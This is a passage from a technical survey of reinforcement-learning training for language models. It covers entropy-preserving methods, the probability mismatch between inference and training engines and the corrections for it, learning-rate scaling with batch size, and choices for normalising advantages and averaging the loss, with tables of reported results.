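| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
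| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% | 46% | +198% |

On AppWorld, every method that limited the loss of entropy beat GRPO. REPO-R and the ordinary entropy bonus differed by no more than the variation between runs, so REPO-R's clearest advantage there is its lower memory use. On competition mathematics, GRPO beat all three methods designed to preserve entropy. DAPO's entropy rose about sixfold, and it scored lowest. ADAPO reduced the excess entropy but didn't remove it, perhaps because its upper limit can't go below the ordinary 1.2.

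RLOO used no entropy control, yet it did about as well as the best controlled method on AppWorld and had the highest score on the mathematics test. If sampling is fast enough, using fresh samples for every update may therefore be a better first step than adding a controller. Controllers are more useful when a trainer has to reuse samples or run sampling and training in parallel.

Other methods act only on the few tokens that change entropy most. Cui and colleagues calculate how much each token contributes to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Their Clip-Cov removes the gradients of a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, and their KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. In verl's results for Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO scored 45.8 on average, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. With a 7-billion-weight model, the gain over GRPO was only about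 2 points. Wang, Xie and colleagues drop penalised tokens that, by their own formula, have unusually large effects on entropy. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 53% to 60–62% on held-out problems from the training set's source.

Such methods use the reward to identify which tokens matter, so they can't restore a run once its responses stop receiving any. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups had equal rewards and Clip-Cov rarely had a token to act on.

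## When the sampling and training software disagree

Even a run that uses fresh samples for every update is not exactly on-policy. Most trainers load the same weights into an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which generates the rollouts, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, which computes the gradients. The two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities, so the policy that generates the text differs slightly from the one that the trainer updates. This training-inference mismatch can make a run collapse even when it is tiny on average.

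### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, for example, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, because each result rounds back down, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Engines usually add in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

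*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes two causes of the disagreement. First, the sampling and training software use different code for the same operation, because some of the fastest routines for sampling don't work in training. Second, even a single routine can give different results for the same text, because the number of other responses in the batch affects how the GPU splits up its sums. Many trainers also sample in 8-bit arithmetic to save time and train in 16-bit, which increases the disagreement.

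For a few tokens, the gap between the two engines' probabilities is far larger than average. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1 in log-probability, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In another example, Qwen3-8B had written "The problem states". The inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine's most likely next token was a colon followed by a line break.

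Some apparent mismatch comes from recording errors. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a sampler may draw only from the most likely tokens but report probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Converting sampled tokens to text and back can also produce a different token sequence. Trainers can fix both problems by recording the distribution the sampler actually used and passing on the original tokens instead of text.

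### Mismatch times staleness

Let μ be the inference engine's probability for a sampled token, π_old the training engine's probability with the same weights, and π its probability after some updates. Zheng and colleagues split the importance ratio into two factors:

π / μ = (π_old / μ) × (π / π_old).

The first factor is the mismatch and the second is the staleness. If the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.54, the mismatch is 0.96, the staleness is 1.125, and the importance ratio is 1.08. To measure the factors separately, the trainer has to run the training engine once with the old weights.

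Like staleness, mismatch can compound over a long response. If the ratio is 1.001 on each of 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000. But errors in random directions mostly cancel. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Errors in the same direction are therefore much more dangerous than ordinary rounding noise.

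Zhang, Li and colleagues prove in *Beyond Precision* (2026) that the mismatch shifts the expected gradient by at most a constant times the square of the response length. The bound is quadratic because each token adds its own error and also changes the text that later tokens continue. The actual error may be much smaller.

### Why exact correction is too noisy

Weighting each token by the mismatch ratio k = π_old/μ corrects its probability, given the text before it. The weights can be very uneven, though. Write p for the training engine's probability and q for the inference engine's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement by the difference in log-odds, which they call the displacement:

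ε = log( p / (1 - p) ) - log( q / (1 - q) ).

Multiplying e^ε by 1 - p gives p(1 - q)/q, which equals k - p. Therefore

k = p + (1 - p) e^ε.

A given displacement changes the ratio much more when the model gives the token a low probability. A displacement of 1 gives a ratio of 1.02 when p is 0.99 and 2.55 when p is 0.1. In a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of the displacement varied by a factor of only 1.8 across all levels of confidence, while that of log k varied by a factor of about 320,000. A large ratio may therefore mean only that the model gave the token a low probability.

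The exact correction is unbiased because rare, heavy weights make up for the many samples in which a token is missing. Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the inference engine gives it 0.0001. The token appears about once in 10,000 samples from that position, with a weight of 1,000. Averaged over all samples, its weight is 0.1, which matches the training engine's probability. But most batches don't contain the token, and when one does, the token may determine most of the update.

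Yu and colleagues measured this problem in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. The average of e^ε was about 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. The factor 1 - p removes most of this variation, but their bound on the gradient's noise was still more than 20 times as large with the exact correction as with none. Nearly all the variance came from ratios above 1, because a ratio can never fall below p.

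### Caps, masks and centred scores

Trainers therefore usually accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Truncated importance sampling caps k, as CISPO caps the importance ratio, often at 2. Masking instead drops any token whose ratio falls outside a set range. Yu and colleagues put the limit on e^ε, so the cap on k depends on the token's probability:

weight = min( k, 1 + λ(1 - p) ).

With their setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 1.02 at p = 0.99 and 3.07 at p = 0.1. The table compares the three rules, using an illustrative range for masking.

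| p | Displacement | Exact ratio | Capped at 2 | Masked outside 0.5 to 2 | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.55 | 2 | 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 18.2 | 2 | 0 | 3.07 |

A fixed cap cuts the weight of an uncertain token with an ordinary displacement but not that of a confident token with an extreme displacement. The calibrated cap does the opposite. To test whether this matters, Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, three times with each method, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

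| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated cap did best on all three models, but its lead over masking was about as large as the variation between runs. A test on the smallest model gives stronger evidence. A fixed cap of 1.13 lowered the weights of 4.3% of tokens, close to the calibrated cap's 3.8%, yet average accuracy fell to 8.9%. The choice of tokens to cap can therefore matter more than the number capped. Raising unusually low weights did even worse, with an accuracy of 6.0%.

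Another method changes the score instead of the weight. The average score is zero only if the samples come from the policy being trained. In the two-answer policy, suppose the training engine gives A a probability of 0.25 and the inference engine gives it 0.30. The scores of A and B are 0.75 and -0.25, so their average over the samples is 0.3 × 0.75 - 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.05. Even if both answers have an advantage of 1, the update makes A more likely, which moves the policy towards the sampler. If both have an advantage of -1, the policy moves away from the sampler.

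GRPO's baseline doesn't prevent this, because advantages average zero over a group but are still positive on average after a promising start and negative after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin's score centring removes the pull by subtracting the average score at each position, which here gives scores of 0.70 and -0.30.

Li and colleagues compared these corrections on Countdown puzzles, training Qwen3-0.6B for 40 updates. One sampler had the current weights but ran in 8-bit arithmetic, while the other ran in 16-bit but kept its initial weights throughout. Training with fresh 16-bit samples reached 46.5% accuracy.

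| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The test set had only 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the ranking clearly depends on the source of the error. The 8-bit sampler's error stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token during these short runs, while the stale sampler's error kept growing as the policy changed. Any bias a correction left then affected the next update, which could increase the error again.

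Ordinary clipping doesn't solve the first problem. In the PPO runs, the clipping ratio compared two versions of the policy within the training engine, so it didn't include the mismatch between the sampling and training software. With the 8-bit sampler, PPO reached 26.2%, about the same as with no correction.

Capping the ratios also has a limit. Li and colleagues track the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. If 1% of tokens have a ratio of 11 and the rest have a ratio of 0.9, this fraction is about one half, so the batch is about as informative as one half as large. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with capped ratios began to drift away from on-policy training when the fraction fell below one half, at update 11. Their method centres the scores to correct the mismatch, clips the staleness ratio, and sends new weights to the sampler whenever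 the fraction falls below one half. On the larger model, this prevented the collapses that occurred with clipping alone. On the smaller one, it gave no better accuracy than capping and centring together.

### What happens without the mismatch

The Qwen team tested the correction in a run with one update per batch, where the staleness factor is 1 and only the mismatch remains. They used the same 8-bit stress test as in their clipping experiments. The basic policy gradient, weighted by the mismatch ratio, was more stable than any variant they tried. When they removed the weight, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Uncorrected mismatch can therefore cause a run to collapse, but the test doesn't show how often the problem arises with more precise sampling.

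The zero-mismatch test comes closer to isolating the cause because it removes the mismatch itself. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, that uses the same code as the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so its probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. They compared it with vLLM in REINFORCE training, with one update per batch and no correction for mismatch.

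With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. The VeXact run was also more stable than the vLLM run with Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model. Only the sampler differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that mismatch helped to cause the collapse.

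When GRPO makes several updates per batch, its clipping ratio needs an old probability for each token. The trainer can recompute this probability in the training engine or use the one the inference engine recorded. Training Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM was unstable either way. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, and runs with two other random seeds and a Llama model led to the same conclusion.

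If the trainer recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens, the ratio leaves out the mismatch, and the samples are treated as if the training engine had generated them. Using the probabilities recorded during sampling includes the mismatch, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and that improvement may not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, 17.3% of the changes in token log-probability had the opposite sign to the advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. The absence of any is surprising, because updates to other tokens could also move a probability the wrong way.

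*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also used VeXact to judge the corrections. Capping token weights and discarding responses with a large total mismatch came close to the exact run. Discarding responses by the mismatch ratio worked better than discarding them by the full ratio, which also includes changes in the policy itself. A trainer can therefore recover most of the stability without exact sampling, but must largely guess the thresholds without an exact run for comparison. Exact sampling requires a fixed order of addition, which prevents some of the optimisations that make inference fast.

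Partial matching can also help. Khatri and colleagues switched the model's last layer, which produces the score for each possible token, to 32-bit arithmetic in both engines. The fitted ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond their margin of error. Undoing the change in their final recipe hurt Llama-4 Scout, the mixture-of-experts model, but made little difference to the dense eight-billion-weight model. A plausible reason for the small difference is that the final recipe caps the weights of tokens with large ratios, whereas the earlier one dropped those tokens, sometimes only because of a numerical error.

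### When the engines choose different experts

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to this mismatch because a tiny numerical difference can change which parts of the model process a token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores all the experts and selects only the few with the highest scores. If the lowest-scoring expert selected has a score of 2.001 and the next one has 2.000, an error of 0.002 can swap them. Later layers then receive a different input, which can change their choice of experts too.

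Yu and colleagues compared the outputs of the sampling and training engines at 6,000 positions, using a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model before reinforcement learning. The engines' log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 0.003% of possible next tokens in the dense model and 9.87% in the mixture-of-experts model. In the latter, the engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of 24 layers, and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Large differences were about four times as common where the engines disagreed in at least seven layers as where they agreed in all of them.

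Even when both engines chose the same experts in every layer for a token, the differences were spread three times as widely as in the dense model. This may be because the engines had already chosen different experts for earlier tokens. The comparison is observational, so it can't show how much of the mismatch would disappear if both engines always used the same experts.

Routing replay enforces that agreement. In the version called R3 (rollout routing replay), the inference engine records which experts it chose for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, notes that using the records adds little overhead, but moving them adds a lot. For each token, they contain one 32-bit number for every expert chosen in every layer. With 48 layers and eight experts chosen per layer, a 10,000-token response needs about 15 megabytes.

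*Stale but Stable* describes a form of R3 that fixes which experts are used but computes their weighting with the current router, so the router can still learn. The engines' other calculations can still differ. A simpler version, R2, replays the expert selection that the training engine computed with the old model weights. This keeps the selection fixed across several updates but does not address disagreement between the engines.

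Reports differ on how much replay helps. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important stability change specific to mixture-of-experts models. ZAYA1 uses one expert per token in each layer, so a single routing difference replaces the only expert the layer uses for that token. Zheng and colleagues found that, with one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but didn't improve performance, and the run still collapsed quickly without the mismatch ratio. R2 did better than R3 with two updates per batch, but their runs with four or eight updates needed R3, the stricter form of replay.

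This pattern probably arises because replay changes the policy being trained. Suppose the sampler used experts 2 and 7 for a token, but the current router would choose 2 and 5. With replay, expert 7 gets a gradient from the token and expert 5 gets none, even though the model would now use expert 5. When the samples are fresh, this bias may outweigh the benefit of keeping the calculation consistent. That benefit grows as the policy moves further from the one that generated the samples, but the recorded choices also become outdated. *PR2* (2026) tries to predict how the router will change instead of replaying old choices.

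In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose letting the current router choose the experts and discarding the 8% of responses for which the two engines' use of experts differs most. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 8-bit sampling and compared this filter, combined with capped ratios, against R3 and against capped ratios alone. The table gives each run's best accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

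| Training | GRPO | With R3 | With capped ratios | With capped ratios and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 65.2% | 65.4% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| 4 updates per batch | 50.8% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| 16 updates per batch | 40.0% | 48.7% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Asynchronous | 50.7% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 59.6% |

R3 again made almost no difference with one update per batch and helped more with several. It did worse than capped ratios throughout, but Jin and colleagues tested it alone, whereas the Qwen team combined it with a capped ratio, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues' results show that R3 doesn't replace the ratio correction, but not whether adding R3 to the correction helps. R3's effect also varied by task. With 16 updates per batch, it lowered the best score on a set of logic puzzles from 61.1% to 53.1%.

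The original R3 paper, by Ma and colleagues, did report gains with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps and sampled in 16-bit arithmetic, a milder test than 8-bit.

### A numerical fault or an optimisation failure?

If rounding causes the mismatch, more precise arithmetic should reduce it. Qi and colleagues (2025) recommended running both engines in float16, which rounds more finely than bfloat16. The earlier AppWorld runs showed that float16 can also affect entropy. In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that float16 covers a much narrower range of values, so large gradients can overflow, and that precision is only one source of mismatch. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, float16 raised average accuracy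 by less than 0.3 points compared with no correction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch behind these collapses is mainly an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, as the mismatch and gradient size both rose. Switching to float16 led to a similar collapse. Of the corrections based on importance ratios, only capping token weights prevented collapse.

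Reducing the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch low with the same engines and number format. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose starting at the higher rate and halving it at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its initial value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the number of steps before responses suddenly become longer. The schedule stabilised models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and worked with float16. The factor of 1.8 comes from trying three intervals on each of two models, so it is a rough guide at best.

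Their results show that mismatch depends on the model's weights as well as the software. The same rounding errors can have larger effects in some regions of the weights than in others, and the learning rate influences which regions a run enters. Liu and colleagues provide separate evidence. They reduced each token's advantage by the absolute difference between the two engines' probabilities, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 lowered it by 0.02. The policy learned to keep the mismatch small, and training no longer collapsed.

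However, penalising every small difference also slowed learning and lowered the final score. Liu and colleagues got better results when they applied the penalty only above a threshold. A small mismatch therefore seems harmless, and using the reward to force it towards zero can hurt training more than it helps.

Numerical differences could still be a cause of the instability rather than a symptom. The float16 run is only weak evidence against this, because finer rounding reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. The engines still use different code and add numbers in different orders. A simultaneous rise in mismatch and gradient size doesn't show which caused the other, since a noisy gradient could move the weights to a region more sensitive to numerical differences, and a larger mismatch could make the gradient worse.

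The VeXact runs are the best evidence for a numerical cause. They used the same training settings as the vLLM runs, and matching the engines was enough to keep them stable, so the optimisation settings alone did not cause the collapse in those experiments. The learning-rate experiments show that smaller updates can also keep training stable, even with mismatched engines. Both results make sense if mismatch and large updates reinforce each other, because removing either one would break the cycle.

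The cycle doesn't always start. In 8-bit runs by Li and colleagues, the numerical error stayed nearly constant, but those runs lasted only 40 updates, while the other models collapsed after about 300.

A more decisive test would be to run VeXact on Zhang and colleagues' task at both learning rates. If the run with exact sampling and the higher rate also collapsed around step 300, the rising mismatch in their experiment would be mostly a symptom. If that run stayed stable, lowering the learning rate would be a workaround for a numerical fault, and the slower learning it causes would be avoidable.

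## Setting the learning rate and batch size

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size sets how many rollouts the trainer averages to choose the direction. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a supervised run too, but reinforcement learning leaves less room for error because each rollout provides little information.

Supervised training typically provides around one bit of information per token of example text, whereas policy-gradient training gives a response of several thousand tokens a single score. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates that this score provides about one bit, however long the response is. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, which requires a success rate of 50%. At a success rate of 1%, it provides only 0.08 bits on average.

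When a batch contains very few correct responses, chance can decide how well a run does. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training a model of about one billion weights on school mathematics, with a prompt format in which it initially answered only 0.23% of questions correctly, so a batch of 256 responses contained about 0.6 correct ones on average. After 80 updates, one run had reached 8.9% accuracy, while another that differed only in its random seed was at 1.3%.

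A bad update also degrades the next batch of training data, because the updated model generates it, whereas a supervised run still trains on the same good text and can often recover. If the model's success rate drops from 30% to 1%, the share of 16-rollout groups that contain both successes and failures falls from over 99% to 15%.

Researchers had already learned how much such settings matter from training simulated robots with PPO. Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details, including how the trainer scaled rewards and lowered the learning rate during a run, mattered more than clipping. Together, these details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, an earlier algorithm. Two implementations of the same algorithm could therefore give different results largely because of such details.

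### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Treat each rollout's contribution to the gradient as the true gradient ḡ plus independent noise with total variance σ². Averaging b rollouts divides the variance by b, so the average squared length of the estimate ĝ is

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + σ²/b.

The two terms are equal when b = σ²/‖ḡ‖², a quantity called the gradient noise scale. A gradient estimate from a much smaller batch is nearly all noise. For the two-answer policy with the average reward as its baseline, the noise scale is 1.3 samples when the correct answer has probability 0.25, and 97 when it has probability 0.01. Training therefore needs larger batches when correct answers are rare.

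In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues used the noise scale to predict when larger batches stop paying off. If the developers retune the learning rate for every batch size B, the number of updates K and the number of samples N needed to reach a target are approximately

K = K_min (1 + B_crit/B) and N = K_min (B + B_crit),

where K_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch. The critical batch size, B_crit, is roughly the noise scale. With K_min = 100 and B_crit = 1,000:

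| Batch size | Updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1,100,000 |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 reduces the number of updates by 82% but requires 82% more samples. Increasing it again to 10,000 saves few further updates and multiplies the number of samples by 5.5.

The noise scale can be very large for language models. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan et al., 2026) measured it while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. Even after averaging over a batch of 512 or 4,096 responses, the squared length of the gradient was within 4% of what pure noise would produce. The estimated noise scale was above 60,000 responses for all but the first few updates.

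### Why the rate should grow with the square root of the batch

Adam, the optimiser in most of these runs, divides the gradient for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. When noise dominates, that size is about σ/√b, so an update with learning rate η is approximately

η ĝ / (σ/√b) = η √b ĝ/σ.

On average, the update moves the weights a distance of η√b‖ḡ‖/σ along the true gradient ḡ. Each update uses b responses, so the weights move η‖ḡ‖/(σ√b) per response. To keep this distance constant as the batch grows, the learning rate η has to grow in proportion to √b.

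Suppose a rate of 1e-6 works with 1,024 rollouts per update. With 8,192, the rule gives 1e-6 × √8, or about 2.8e-6. The large-batch run makes one update where the small-batch run makes eight. Its rate is 2.8 times as high, and its less noisy gradient makes Adam's divisor 2.8 times smaller, so its update goes 2.8 × 2.8 = 8 times as far along the true gradient as one small-batch update. The random part of the movement matches too, because eight independent random steps carry the weights about √8 times as far as one. If the rate stayed at 1e-6, the large-batch update would go only 35% as far along the true gradient as the eight small-batch updates. If the rate grew in proportion to the batch, to 8e-6, it would go 2.8 times as far as they do.

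Plain gradient descent has no such divisor, so the same argument gives a rate proportional to b. Even with Adam, the square-root rule should fail once the batch is large enough to average away most of the noise, because the divisor then stops shrinking. A pretraining result gives the rule some support. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56, though with a different optimiser.

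### Testing the rule

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the rule at Tencent in August 2026 (*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a mixture-of-experts model, on 4,853 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per prompt. They made one update per batch, and when they changed the batch size they adjusted only the learning rate. All runs used the same hardware. The table shows what each run needed to reach about 77% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

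| Prompts per update | Learning rate | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.7e-6 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1e-6 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.4e-6 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2e-6 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.8e-6 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4e-6 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.7e-6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 256, rate not raised | 1e-6 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

With batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts (512 to 8,192 responses), the runs learned nearly the same amount per response. The rule broke down at 2,048 prompts, where the run needed 60% more responses than the 128-prompt run to learn the same amount. The gradients also changed around there. Up to 1,024 prompts, the gradient norm shrank with batch size almost as fast as it would for pure noise. From 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, it fell to 82% of its previous value, compared with 71% for pure noise. The breakdown therefore fits the expectation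 that noise makes up less of the gradient in larger batches, but the team didn't adjust Adam's other settings, and doing so might have extended the range of batch sizes over which the rule held.

PPO gave a similar result with an internal Tencent mixture-of-experts model that uses three billion weights per token. Learning per response stayed nearly constant from 256 to 2,048 responses per update but deviated from that level at 4,096.

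In the last row of the table, doubling the batch size without raising the learning rate required 67% more responses. The team tested the model only at intervals, so the true increase could be as low as 50%. The derivation predicts an increase of about 41%, because the movement per response falls by a factor of √2.

Larger batches saved time because they made sampling more efficient. To generate one token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use a single read for many responses at once. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts made sampling take only 1.53 times as long, although the update took twice as long. A larger batch is therefore faster overall only if it increases throughput by a larger factor than it increases the number of samples needed.

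In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with square-root and linear scaling as batch size increased. They found that 1e-6 was the best rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 1,024 rollouts per update, then raised the batch size to 8,192. Square-root scaling learned faster than a constant rate and avoided the instability of linear scaling. This favours square-root scaling but doesn't show that the exponent is exactly one half, because the comparison covers only one increase in batch size and the three rates (1e-6, 2.8e-6 and 8e-6) are far apart.

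### Several updates per batch

The rule preserves less when a recipe splits each batch into several updates, as many do. Li, Quan and colleagues trained with batches of 512 to 8,192 responses, mostly splitting each into eight updates, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table compares how many responses training took to reach 15% accuracy with batches of 4,096 and 512.

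| Rate for the 512 batch | Responses needed by the 4,096 batch, relative to the 512 batch | Estimated critical batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 1.40 | 9,300 |
| 5e-6 | 1.72 | 4,000 |
| 1e-5 | 2.34 | 1,900 |

They attribute this to curvature. The rule makes a large-batch run travel the same distance in fewer, longer steps, and a long step follows a gradient that is correct only where the step began. Suppose the floor of a valley is one unit away. Eight steps that each cover 20% of the remaining distance end 0.17 units short of it, while a single step eight times as long as the first ends 0.6 units past it. A higher learning rate lengthens every step, so the critical batch size shrinks as the rate rises. McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch size doesn't depend on the rate, because they assumed that developers retune the rate whenever the batch size changes.

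Some of this penalty also appeared with one update per batch, where the 4,096 batch needed 23% to 43% more responses. That seems to contradict the Tencent study, but the conflict may be small, because the study's smallest batch also needed fewer responses than the others and its widely spaced tests could have missed differences of this size.

Failure followed a different pattern from progress. Without clipping, a 4,096 batch began to fail after 56 to 80 updates and a 512 batch after 648, yet both had used between 29,000 and 41,000 responses. Li, Quan and colleagues propose that a run fails once its steady movement in one direction reaches some limit, which gives

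responses before failure ∝ √b / η.

Under the square-root rule, this is constant. Of 18 failed runs, 14 were within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction. The fitted effect of the learning rate was weaker than in the formula, with an exponent of about 0.7, so halving the rate would delay failure by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2. Runs also varied widely. At one setting, a run with one seed failed after about 30,000 responses and later recovered, while a run with another seed had not failed after 147,000.

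With clipping, training ran about twice as long before failing with the small batch and about four times as long with the large batch, whose longer steps push more probability ratios past the clipping limits. Clipping removed only about 0.5% of the large batch's tokens, but the combined gradient of those tokens had more than half the norm of the full gradient. The gap in progress between the two batch sizes remained with or without clipping.

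These results suggest starting with a small batch and enlarging it later. Runs that switched from batches of 512 responses to batches of 4,096 or 8,192 after about 25,000 responses did nearly as well as runs with the best fixed batch size, 1,536. The switch has to come before the small-batch run fails.

### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

A batch of 1,024 responses can contain 128 prompts with eight rollouts each or 64 prompts with 16. Li, Wang and colleagues found similar learning curves for these two configurations, and for the equivalent pair at 2,048 responses. They conclude that the learning rate should be set according to the total number of responses, regardless of how they are divided between prompts and rollouts.

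Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the split between prompts and rollouts per prompt does matter over a wider range. With a total of 8,192 rollouts per update on their easy problems, using more prompts worked better in short runs, and using more rollouts per prompt worked better in long ones. A run passes through all 6,000 problems every six updates with 1,024 prompts per update, but every 188 updates with 32. The wider coverage helps a short run, but a long run eventually overfits to problems it has seen many times. On hard problems, the best split changed irregularly with the length of the run, and too few prompts per update made training unstable.

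The Tencent comparison covers only groups of 8 and 16 responses. It also counts only the responses left after the trainer discarded groups with equal rewards, so it doesn't reflect that a larger group is more likely to contain both a success and a failure. The total number of responses is therefore a sensible guide to the learning rate, but not to how to divide the batch between prompts and responses per prompt.

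### Normalising advantages

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, some recipes divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide at all. This choice matters less with Adam, which divides by the typical size of the gradient, so dividing every advantage in every batch by the same number would leave the updates almost unchanged. But Adam can't cancel the extra weight that per-group division gives to very easy and very hard prompts.

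Khatri and colleagues found that all three versions performed similarly. They chose whole-batch division for ScaleRL because it performed slightly better and has a sounder theoretical basis.

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards matters more when the loss also contains a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. For a prompt that the model solves once in 16 attempts, that standard deviation is 0.24, so removing the division makes the advantages about a quarter as large. A KL penalty with the same β is then about four times as strong relative to the advantages.

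### Averaging the loss by response or by token

The trainer also has to decide how much weight a long response gets. GRPO's division by response length gives every response equal weight. Token averaging gives every token equal weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, propose a compromise that averages over the tokens of the correct responses and those of the wrong ones separately, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each. In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, the shares of the total weight are:

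| Response | By response | By token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 25% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | 25% | 60% | 37.5% |

Dividing each response's loss by its length favours short responses among correct answers and penalises each token of a long response only lightly among wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that these two effects roughly balance in GRPO but cause more trouble in GSPO, which clips whole responses. However, they don't always balance in GRPO. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model had to find objects in crowded images. Shorter outputs were more likely to earn positive advantages early in training, so dividing by length pushed the model to report fewer objects. The remedy was Dr. GRPO's rule, which divides by a fixed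 constant instead.

Token averaging has the opposite weakness. Wrong answers are often longer, so they can dominate the update, as in the table, where they carry 80% of the weight. Huang and colleagues compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy during training, then the final accuracy, both averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model and training set | By response | By token | Balanced |
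|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
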